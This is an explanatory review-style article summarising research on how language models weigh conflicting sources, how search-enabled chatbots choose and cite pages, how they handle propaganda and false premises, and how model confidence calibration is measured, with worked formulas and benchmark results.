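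*Whose Facts Win?* used invented facts so that the 13 models could not rely on what they already knew. The researchers took tables about 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other things, and made altered copies of each in which one detail, such as a date of birth, was different but equally plausible. This gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables.

They also invented the sources, since a real newspaper's politics and history would have become part of the experiment. The newspapers had typical American newspaper names and the government agencies had names like "Civil Registry", each with a fictional place added. The individuals were either people with common names or social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505.

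The model received both tables and a question on which they disagreed, and had to choose answer A or answer B. The researchers didn't have it write anything. They took its probabilities for the tokens "A" and "B" and rescaled them to add up to 1:

$$P(A \mid C) = \frac{P'(A \mid C)}{P'(A \mid C) + P'(B \mid C)}$$

Here $P'$ is the model's original probability and $C$ is the prompt without any sources. In a second prompt, $C'$, the researchers named one source for table A and another for table B. The source preference is the resulting change in the probability of answer A:

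$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If that rises to 70% when table A comes from a civil registry and table B from a social media account, the source preference is 15 percentage points in favour of the registry. Subtracting the first probability accounts for any other reason the model had to lean towards A. Because models can favour an answer for its position, the researchers presented every pair in both orders. They then averaged the results over all pairs.

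All 13 models preferred a table with any named source to one marked "No source available". Overall, they preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. No model had circular preferences, such as government over newspapers, newspapers over individuals, and individuals over government. All the models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's academic title, age and gender had only weak effects.

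A sensible reader might refuse to choose between two unsupported dates of birth. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models gave it little probability, in some cases under 1%. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the most, at 59%. Naming the sources barely changed this probability for most models, and 11 of the 13 still ranked the sources in the same order as before.

### The effect of repetition

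The models' preference for government sources was fragile. The researchers paired a table from a government agency with a conflicting one from social media, the models' most and least preferred types of source, and tried three ways of strengthening the social media side.

| What supported the social media version | Average change in source preference | Which side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
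| The same table twice, from one account | 30 points | Social media |
| The same table twice, from two accounts | 34 points | Social media |
| One table, with two accounts named as its source | 6 points | Government |

The first row contains no new evidence, because the same account is repeating itself. In the third row, two accounts agree, which might reasonably add some support, yet this had little effect. The models responded mostly to seeing the same text again.

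Search results often contain repeated text, such as a news agency report carried by many websites. A chatbot that fetches four copies of a report with the wrong date could favour it over the one official page with the right date. People are also more inclined to believe a claim they have heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Unlike repetition in documents, a user's repetition of a claim also puts social pressure on a chatbot.

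Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Additional training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79% when one version came from a government agency and the other had no source, while keeping 73% of the original preference for government. The training examples contained only newspapers and individual people, so the training also worked on a type of source it hadn't included. Nobody has shown that it works on ordinary web pages, where two sites rarely repeat each other so exactly.

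### What models say and what they follow

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, for example a fictional newspaper or a man called Matthew Chen. They tested 13 models on 15 contrasts between sources, for a total of 195 comparisons, and checked the answers against the models' behaviour when the tables conflicted.

In 139 cases, the stated preference had the same direction as the observed one but was significantly stronger. In 38 cases, both preferences were significant but had opposite directions. For instance, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B followed younger people over older ones when the tables conflicted, but rated older people as more credible when asked.

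These reversals tended to occur where a model had behaved differently from the others, so the models seemed more alike when asked about credibility than they were in use. One explanation is that a direct question about credibility brings up conventional opinions about sources, which are common in the training data, while a question about someone's date of birth does not. A chatbot asked whether it trusts official sources more than social media will probably say yes, but it may still base an answer on a social media post.

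Khan and colleagues found a similar gap with real sources. They asked 12 models to rank news outlets, academic publications and online shops. In a second test, the models chose the better of two versions of a news story, paper or product that had the same meaning but different source names. Agreement between the two rankings varied widely across models and types of source. GPT-4.1 mini seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but those with more followers when it chose between stories.

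Their results also show that source preferences can be sensible. The models chose the version labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about medicine, but only 19% of the time when they were about computer vision. A fixed ranking of journals couldn't produce this pattern, so the models must have taken the journal's field into account.

The models were less good at recognising the same source under another name. GPT-4.1 nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was labelled by name, but only 53% of the time when it was labelled with its X handle, @apfactcheck, and 51% with the web address of its X account, which is close to chance. The service's own web address caused no such problem. Khan and colleagues warn that models could also wrongly trust an impostor whose handle resembles a trusted name.

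### Telling a model to ignore the source

In a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues used articles about 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that groups left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event. A model read one article of each kind and picked one. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles.

Outlet names strongly affected which articles most of the larger models preferred. Right-leaning articles did better when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, so part of the skew against them came from the name. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles and sometimes increased it.

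The models did follow other instructions. When choosing between sellers on Amazon, GPT-4.1 nano picked the cheapest offer 48% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. It may be easier for a model to apply a criterion found in the text, such as price, than to remove the influence of a name it has already processed. If so, "use the page with the most recent date" would be a more useful instruction than "don't be biased".

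### Choosing a worse option

Source preferences matter most when they lead a model to a worse choice. Song, Park and colleagues tested this in *Source Preference in the Wild* (October 2026) with 12 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models acted as agents, running their own web searches and selecting from the results. They handled 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or academic papers.

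A model may choose one shop more often because it has better products or appears higher in the results. To rule out these explanations, Song and colleagues compared items that met the same requirements and rotated each list of results so that every item appeared once in every position. They used these comparisons to rate each source, much as chess players are rated from their game results. Every model preferred some sources and avoided others in all three areas, and the models largely agreed on which. For example, ten of the 12 preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

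The researchers then paired items so that one met every requirement the other met, plus one more, and considered the cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from a source the model tended to avoid, the agent selected the worse item a median of 68% of the time across models and areas. When the sources were swapped, it did so 2% of the time. When both sources were neutral, it did so 19% of the time, which gives an idea of how often agents choose the worse item for reasons other than source preference.

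The 68% figure can't be attributed entirely to the source's name, because a preferred website might write better descriptions, and another model had judged whether each item met the requirements from its title and a short extract. So Song and colleagues also changed the source labels while keeping the titles and descriptions the same. Items did better with a preferred source's label in every model and every area. Hiding the sources weakened the preferences.

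They also tested how such a preference could arise by training agents on examples in which one source usually had the better item. The agents learned to prefer that source, and balancing the examples reduced an existing preference. This resembles the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues in which a model absorbed more from definitions whose tag had been reliable. In both cases, models learned through ordinary training to use a source's track record as a shortcut, and kept using it when the track record no longer applied.

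Missing information made the problem worse, apparently because the agents filled the gap with assumptions about the source. They relied less on the source when the researchers supplied the missing details or used a prompt that countered these assumptions. That prompt worked better than Khan and colleagues' instruction not to be biased, perhaps because it addressed a specific cause, though the two studies also used different tasks and models.

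### Limits of the experiments

None of these experiments measures whether source preferences make a chatbot's factual answers more accurate. The conflicts in *Whose Facts Win?* have no true answer, because the people and buildings don't exist. The paper shows that a government label changes a model's choice, but not whether the model is right to follow it. A model would usually be right to follow a government label on a question like a drug's approval date.

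With real facts, one of the sources may match what the model learned in training. A chatbot that learned the July date might follow the FDA's page because the date matches, and ignore the name. Real sources are also reliable on different subjects. A government agency is a good source for its own decisions but may be a poor one for criticism of them.

Another limitation is that the models in *Whose Facts Win?* had to choose from fixed options and could not reason step by step or write an answer. A chatbot could report both Leqembi dates, name the two pages and explain that there were two approvals. The option to abstain only partly makes up for the forced choice, because a model that abstains still can't describe the disagreement.

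Most of the models were small or are now old. Those in *Whose Facts Win?* had between 3 billion and 72 billion weights, and the rating studies mainly used models from 2024 and early 2025. But the problem does not necessarily shrink as models improve. Khan and colleagues found stronger source preferences in larger models, and Song and colleagues found stronger ones in the newer Qwen and Llama models than in their predecessors. Neither group tested whether larger or newer models are also more susceptible to repetition.

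Most of these tests give the model the competing sources directly. In a commercial assistant, search software first selects which pages the model receives, so the complete product can do better or worse in an audit than these tests would suggest.

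## How well search-enabled assistants choose and cite sources

If a user asks a search-enabled assistant when the FDA approved Leqembi, the model turns the question into one or more search queries. A search engine ranks pages for each query, and the software fetches some of them. The model then writes an answer from the passages that seem relevant, and either the model or a separate program attaches links. Most users see only the answer and the links.

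An error at any of these stages can make the answer wrong. A query that leaves out the word "traditional" may bring up only pages about the January approval. The search engine may rank an old news story above the FDA's press release, or the release may be missing from its index. The model may misread a page or put the right link after the wrong sentence. It may detect some of these errors because the evidence is in its input. For example, it can compare a page's date with the question, or check a sentence against the page cited for it. But the fetched pages don't show whether the search engine missed a better one.

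### Where the errors come from

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) traced chatbots' wrong answers to these stages. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they collected articles from six regional BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used Gemini 3 Flash to turn each day's articles into 150 multiple-choice questions about details such as a figure or the location of a meeting, for a total of 2,100. Six chatbots with web search answered the questions, typically within a day of the articles' publication.

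Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, 69.0%. These are good results for news that is only hours old, but they depend heavily on search. Without it, the chatbots got only 51 to 61% of the US and Canadian questions right, where guessing would give 20%. The answer options also helped. On one day's questions in April, average accuracy was 87% with options and about 70% without.

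The chatbots made 1,497 errors. In 39% of these, the search found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33% it found a page on the right subject that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but the search returned English-language shipping reports that put it at 10 to 12%, and the chatbot based its answer on those. Only 3% of the errors came from misreading the correct page.

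A model can often detect that a search has found nothing useful, and then search again or tell the user. The question about the sailors is harder, because the shipping report seems to answer it and nothing in the report looks wrong. The model would have to fetch another source and find that the figures differ.

The percentages are approximate because three language models sorted the errors into categories, and all three agreed on only a little over half of them. A search may also fail partly because the assistant wrote a poor query.

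### Questions that contain a mistake

A user's question can contain an error. Suzgun and colleagues tested four of the chatbots on 100 questions about US and Canadian news, each with one detail changed. One question was who the six survivors of an avalanche were, although the article had described the nine victims. A model that only matched the wording would choose the option that described the victims.

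When questions contained false details, Grok 4's accuracy fell to 70%, Claude's to 46% and GPT-5's to 19%, compared with 88 to 96% for ordinary questions from the same days. A model can detect a false detail if the pages it fetches contradict the question. Gemini 3 Pro flagged or corrected 80% of the false details, Claude 78% and GPT-5 36%. Claude's results show that a model can detect the mistake and still choose the wrong answer, though the warning would help the user. Real users' mistakes probably reduce accuracy less, because these questions were designed to mislead.

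*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2026) found that a user's beliefs had little effect on which sources assistants chose. In the second half of 2025, the researchers gave four assistants 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. In half of the prompts the user wanted to check the claim, and in the other half the user believed it. With GPT-4o, citations of sources with low credibility rose from 1.8% to 2.7% when the user believed the claim, which is within the margin of error, and the other assistants changed even less. New rumours would be a harder test, because fact-checking articles already existed for these claims and the assistants cited fact-checking sites in 63 to 90% of conversations.

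### Which pages the search can reach

All six chatbots in the BBC test did worst in Hindi, where their average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89 to 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The models write fluent Hindi, so Suzgun and colleagues blame the search stage for the gap. The test's design may also explain some of it. The researchers sent all the queries from American servers, and BBC Hindi carries more local stories, which the chatbots found difficult in every language.

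Publishers can also use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs not to read their websites, as the BBC does to protect its articles. Grok 4 attributed 28.5% of its answers to the BBC, while GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Claude almost never cited it and mostly found the same facts elsewhere. A chatbot may therefore cite a second-hand report because it could not open the original, and a user who asks whether the source is good may not learn this.

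### How good the cited pages are

In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) rated 3,996 web pages that 12 systems returned for 100 questions. The systems were eight models with search, three AI search tools, and Google's top five results. They rated each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including relevance, factual accuracy, freshness and the reputation of the site, and combined these ratings into a score out of 100. GPT-5's pages scored 89.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast's 83.4. The other ten systems scored between 78.3 and 81.8, with Google at 79.9.

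GPT-5 did better than Google mainly because it chose more reputable sites. Its pages averaged 4.7 points for reputation, compared with 4.2 for Google's, while both averaged 3.9 for relevance. Across all the systems, a page's freshness was almost unrelated to its other qualities, so a page from an excellent source can easily be out of date.

A language model gave the ratings. On a sample of 45 pages, its scores typically differed from two graduate students' by about half a point, so the small differences between most of the systems don't mean much. One of the researchers also works for Gensee, whose search tool came third.

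Models can sometimes make up for a poor search. When Jin and colleagues connected two DeepSeek models to the lowest-rated search tool, the sources scored 70.1 with the ordinary model and 75.8 with the one that reasons before it answers. When the results of a laptop search didn't address some of the buyer's requirements, the reasoning model searched again for those. Vykopal and colleagues saw a similar difference when GPT-5 automatically switched to a slower "thinking" mode, which it did in 58 of 600 conversations. In that mode, 86% of its rated citations were to credible sources, compared with 70% otherwise. Those 58 conversations may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the mode may not explain the whole difference.

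Other audits also found that assistants mostly cite respectable sites. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. The sites that the Overviews cited were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results, and nearly 30% of them did not appear on that page. An earlier study by Aral and colleagues found that Overviews cited less credible sources than ordinary search. That study used broader categories of credibility and older searches, and either could explain the difference.

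Assistants whose sources are credible on average can still sometimes cite bad ones. In Vykopal and colleagues' test, only 2% of GPT-5's rated citations were to sources with low credibility, but it cited about 20 sources per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation site. Perplexity cited about six sources per conversation, and 3.5% of its conversations included a disinformation site.

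Assistants also cite AI-generated pages. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), detection software, which can be wrong, classified 27.8% of the citations in Microsoft's Copilot as links to AI-generated text. Such pages can be accurate, but they make it harder to tell whether two sources are independent. Across the whole audit, they came from 1,754 sites, two thirds of which had only one such page in the sample, so a list of banned sites would catch few of them.

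### Whether the pages support the answer

To measure groundedness, Vykopal and colleagues split each answer into single statements and had a language model compare them with extracts from the cited pages. The table shows the results alongside the quality of the sources. Its middle columns leave out sites without a credibility rating. They don't add up to 100% because some sources, such as social media, count as mixed.

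| Assistant | Citations of credible sources | Citations of sources with low credibility | Statements that a cited page supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% |

Qwen Chat had better sources than GPT-5 but reported them less faithfully. The language model used to check their statements had only five short extracts for each statement, so it may have missed support elsewhere on a page.

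Popular Science's figure of 11% unsupported statements in Google's AI Overviews comes from Xu and colleagues, who checked 98,020 statements. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of them. For another 7.0%, the researchers found nothing on the subject in the text they could retrieve, which is a less serious fault and may sometimes reflect an incomplete copy of the page. The quality of a source had little to do with whether it supported the statement, so a user who recognises the FDA's name under an answer still has to open the page to check it.

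A page that supports a statement is weak evidence for it if the page isn't credible. On local claims, GPT-5's cited pages supported 83% of its statements, but credible pages supported only 64%.

An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) describes a test in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. But several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and some gave outdated figures or policies as current. A link to a genuine government page would not reveal either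 fault unless the user knew which nation or year the page covered, though the model could detect both if the page states its scope and date.

Full Fact also found that answers to the same question could change over time, so a single test of a chatbot can miss an error that a user would see on another day.

### Missing and broken links

In early 2025, many AI search tools could not reliably identify a news article from an excerpt. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) describes a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging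 from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

Grok 3 cited a link that led to an error page in 154 of its 200 answers, which the software could have caught by opening the link. Other tools linked to copies of an article on sites such as Yahoo News, sometimes even when the AI company had a licensing deal with the original publisher. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers.

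The Tow Center had found similar problems with ChatGPT alone in November 2024. The 2026 audits set different tasks, so their better results are not a measure of how much the tools have improved. Assistants that cite sources more often also aren't necessarily more accurate. GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers to Suzgun and colleagues but came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 85% and came third.

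The same product can also give no links in one answer and dozens in the next. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found no citations in 14.5% of ChatGPT's responses, 7.1% of Google's AI Overviews and 0.3% of Perplexity's responses. ChatGPT still averaged 32 citations per answer in English because a few answers had very many.

### Citations chosen after the answer

Abbas and colleagues found that an assistant may cite a page that supports its answer without having taken the answer from that page. Sometimes this happens because the system is designed to write the answer first and then search for pages to go with it. Other systems give the model the pages, let it write an answer without links, and look for supporting pages in a separate step. In both designs, the links cannot show how the model arrived at its answer. Links that the model writes as part of the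 answer can show this, but are not guaranteed to.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited page supports the statement, and faithful only if the page also influenced what the model wrote. If a model produces Leqembi's July approval date from its training data and then links to the FDA's release, the citation is correct, but it is not faithful if the release didn't affect the answer.

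Researchers tested Command R+, which its developer trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited a passage for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The phrase alone added no evidence for the answer.

When the model repeated the phrase in its new answer, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else. The model apparently chose some of its citations by matching words.

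Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but their experiment doesn't show that this many answers came from the model's memory. The passage the model originally cited was still in its input, so the model could have taken the answer from there and added the altered passage as an extra citation. Abbas and colleagues' test, which changed the facts in the passages, measured the use of memory more directly and gave much lower figures. The results of both tests depend on the model, and Wallat and colleagues tested only one, from 2024.

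A correct citation may be enough for a user who only wants to verify a date, since the page supports the date regardless of how the assistant found the page. But when pages disagree, a model that has wrongly memorized January as the date of Leqembi's full approval could cite the news page that gives the same wrong date instead of the FDA's release.

### False stories and topics with few good sources

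Assistants have handled deliberately misleading pages better than many researchers feared. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had recently spread. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true, and in July they put all 30 to six chatbots and four search engines.

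The chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a Ukrainian monastery, for example, all six chatbots rejected the premise of the question "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" They also failed less often than search engines, even though a search engine passed if at least one relevant link on its first page did not repeat the falsehood. Chatbots and search engines led to state-controlled or state-aligned sites at similar rates, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they treated the pages they found.

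The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected to the method, saying that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in normal use.

The point about useful context is partly fair, because NPR counted a partly correct answer as a failed debunking. But for the comparison with search engines, it counted only answers that did not challenge the false story at all. Google is right that 30 questions about propaganda can't show how often everyday answers are wrong. Repeating the test with the same questions might also be misleading, because Google has updated some of the answers and Bing no longer generates summaries for the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft.

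Chatbots did repeat some of the planted stories. When NPR and NewsGuard asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

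Stories like this are hard to check because few reliable pages discuss them. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In Vykopal and colleagues' test, assistants cited disinformation sources about 130 times on the war in Ukraine, and roughly three quarters of these citations were tied to Russian propaganda outlets. They were a small share of the nearly 29,000 citations across all five topics, but such citations can matter a great deal when false pages are the only ones on a subject. The models' tendency to favour repeated text could make this worse.

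A model can sometimes recognise that a story on many pages has a single origin, but only if the pages show where it came from. When ChatGPT was asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, it warned that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

Publishing a correction does not always stop chatbots from giving misinformation. Full Fact (2026) found in August that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims online both before and after it published fact checks on them. A correction can only help if it reaches the model through search or training.

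Models can make good use of the right page once they have it. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a test in which 15 models predicted how the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated more than 6,000 claims. Web search improved OpenAI's models moderately, while Google's often failed to find useful pages. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best model's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 out of 1. Those summaries came from the same articles as the ratings, so the test doesn't show that the model could have judged the claims from raw evidence.

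## How a model's confidence is measured and how far it misses

A user who can't judge a chatbot's sources for Leqembi's approval date can still ask the chatbot how sure it is. The percentage it gives is one of three measures of a model's confidence, which often differ.

### Token probability, stated confidence and agreement

Token probability comes from the calculation that produces the answer. On a multiple-choice question, researchers look up the probability that the model gave to the letter it chose. Open questions are harder, because the model could write the same answer as "6 July 2023" or "July 6, 2023", and the probability is split between the versions. To avoid this, researchers can show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and look up the probability of the word "True", which they call P(True).

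Stated confidence is the percentage or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is. This may not match the model's token probabilities.

Agreement is how often the model gives the same answer when someone repeats the question. The software usually picks tokens with some randomness, so a model that gives "July" a probability of 60% will probably answer "January" a few times in ten.

An ordinary user can get the stated confidence by asking for it. They can also measure agreement by asking the same question in several new chats, where the model can't copy its earlier answer. Chat apps don't normally show token probabilities, and companies often restrict developers' access to them, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can get all three measures.

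### ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort a model's answers into bands by confidence. In each band $b$, they compare the average confidence $\bar p_b$ with the share of right answers $\bar y_b$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each band:

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b \rvert$$

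The Brier score needs no bands. It compares the confidence $p_i$ in each answer with the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better on both measures. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them at 90% confidence and 40 at 60% confidence. It gets 45 of the first group right, or 75%, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. It gets 26 of the second group right, or 65%, so it is underconfident by 5 points.

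$$ECE = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$$

$$B = \frac{45 \times 0.1^2 + 15 \times 0.9^2 + 26 \times 0.4^2 + 14 \times 0.6^2}{100} = 0.218$$

The 15 wrong answers at 90% confidence account for more than half of the Brier score.

The ECE depends on how researchers draw the bands. If they put all 100 answers into one band, the average confidence is 78% and the accuracy 71%, so the ECE falls to 0.07. It falls because the model's overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel out.

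The Brier score also rewards a model for stating its actual chance of being right. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right and the model states confidence $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest, and so best, when $p = q$. But the second term depends on how often the model is right, so a more accurate model can get a better Brier score without being better calibrated.

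Neither number isolates discrimination, which researchers often measure with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. AUROC is 0.5 if confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. In the example it is 0.56. A developer could replace the 90% with 75% and the 60% with 65%, which would reduce the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.204. But the AUROC would still be 0.56, and a user would have almost as much trouble as before finding the 29 wrong answers.

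*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.714 for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts of which open mathematical problems it would solve.

### Frontier models on 2026 tests

ConfidenceBench has 200 multiple-choice questions, which are kept private so that models can't learn the answers in training. They cover mathematics, spatial reasoning, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated their confidence. A human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The table shows some of the results.

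| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.19. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, although all of them answered far more questions correctly than a random guesser would. Larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, had the worst score by a wide margin.

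Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Its confidence ranged widely, and it was right more often when it was more confident.

Two newer models differed sharply in how closely their confidence matched their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models folders of invented financial documents and asked 41 questions, three times each. When the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence every time. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. Claude Fable 5 also stated at least 90% confidence for most of its answers, and these averaged 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy. Another 20 answers, with confidence just below 90%, averaged 86% confidence but 65% accuracy.

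With irrelevant documents added to the folder, Fable 5's most confident answers became slightly overconfident, by 4.6 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol's were overconfident by 17 points. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the grading software rejected some right answers, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". In Sánchez's initial count, 72% of the six models' wrong answers in the fuller folders had confidence of 80% or more. Provisional regrading cut this to about 50%.

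AI companies publish system cards, reports on how they tested a new model, but the factual tests in these reports often don't measure how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists three such tests: Anthropic's own 100Q-Hard, SimpleQA Verified (a revised version of SimpleQA) and AA-Omniscience. The evaluators count each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure, then subtract the incorrect share from the correct share. On 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview was correct on 60.1% of the questions, unsure on 12.9% and incorrect on the remaining 27%, for a net score of about 33.

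A model that got 60% of questions right and guessed wrong on the other 40% would have a net score of only 20, so the method rewards a model for admitting ignorance. But the model doesn't state its confidence as a percentage, so the net score can't show whether the answers it is 80% sure of are right 80% of the time. Anthropic's statement that hallucination is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't show this either, because a model can invent fewer facts and still be too confident about the ones it does invent.

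### Humanity's Last Exam

The leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, is one of the best-known that show calibration next to accuracy. It uses a variant of the ECE that squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The 100-answer example would score 12 points on this measure instead of 11.

According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, the first models tested had accuracy below 10% and errors above 80 points. By autumn 2026, the most accurate model got 54.8% right with an error of 39 points, and the next got 46.5% right with an error of 20. An encyclopedia article with the same title gives figures for February 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 45.9% accuracy and an error of 50 points, Claude Opus 4.6 had 34.4% and 46, and GPT-5 Pro had 31.6% and 49.

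These errors are much smaller than the early ones, but much of the improvement may come from higher accuracy alone. A model that always states 96% confidence has an error of 88 points if it gets 8% of answers right, and only 50 if it gets 46% right. Gemini's result is therefore no better than if it had stated the same confidence every time. The error of 20 is more impressive, because a model with 46.5% accuracy can achieve it only if its average confidence is about 67% or less.

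Low confidence isn't necessarily informative, though. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, found that OpenAI's o3 had an error of 34 points on the exam, far below the 83 of its predecessor o1. When they replaced o3's confidence figures with random numbers from 0 to 100, the error was 36. The model's own figures were barely better than random ones, and they looked better than o1's mainly because they were spread out.

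The way the exam was built also exaggerates overconfidence. Its organisers accepted a question only if several leading models of the time failed it (or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance), which excluded questions that those models answered confidently and correctly. FutureHouse, a research organisation, also suggested in 2025 that the official answers to around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions were wrong. When the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the correct one with 95% confidence counts as badly overconfident.

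### Small open models

The largest gaps in recent audits come from models small enough to run on a laptop. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five models with roughly 3 to 8 billion weights on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with ten options per question. The models got 16 to 29% right. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than their token probabilities for the same answers.

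Token probabilities were sometimes fairly well calibrated. Llama 3.2 3B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.085 based on its token probabilities and 0.625 based on its stated confidence. On four easier tests, neither measure was consistently better.

A large model that answers most questions correctly can't have a gap of 60 points. A model with 83% accuracy can be at most 17 points overconfident on average, even if it always reports 100% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol was close to that maximum, at nearly 16 points in the document test. Its gap is smaller than the small models' because it answers more questions correctly, which is little evidence that it can recognize its own errors. Claude Opus 4.6 is a better counterexample to the small models, since its confidence was lower when it was more likely to be wrong.

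### Earlier findings

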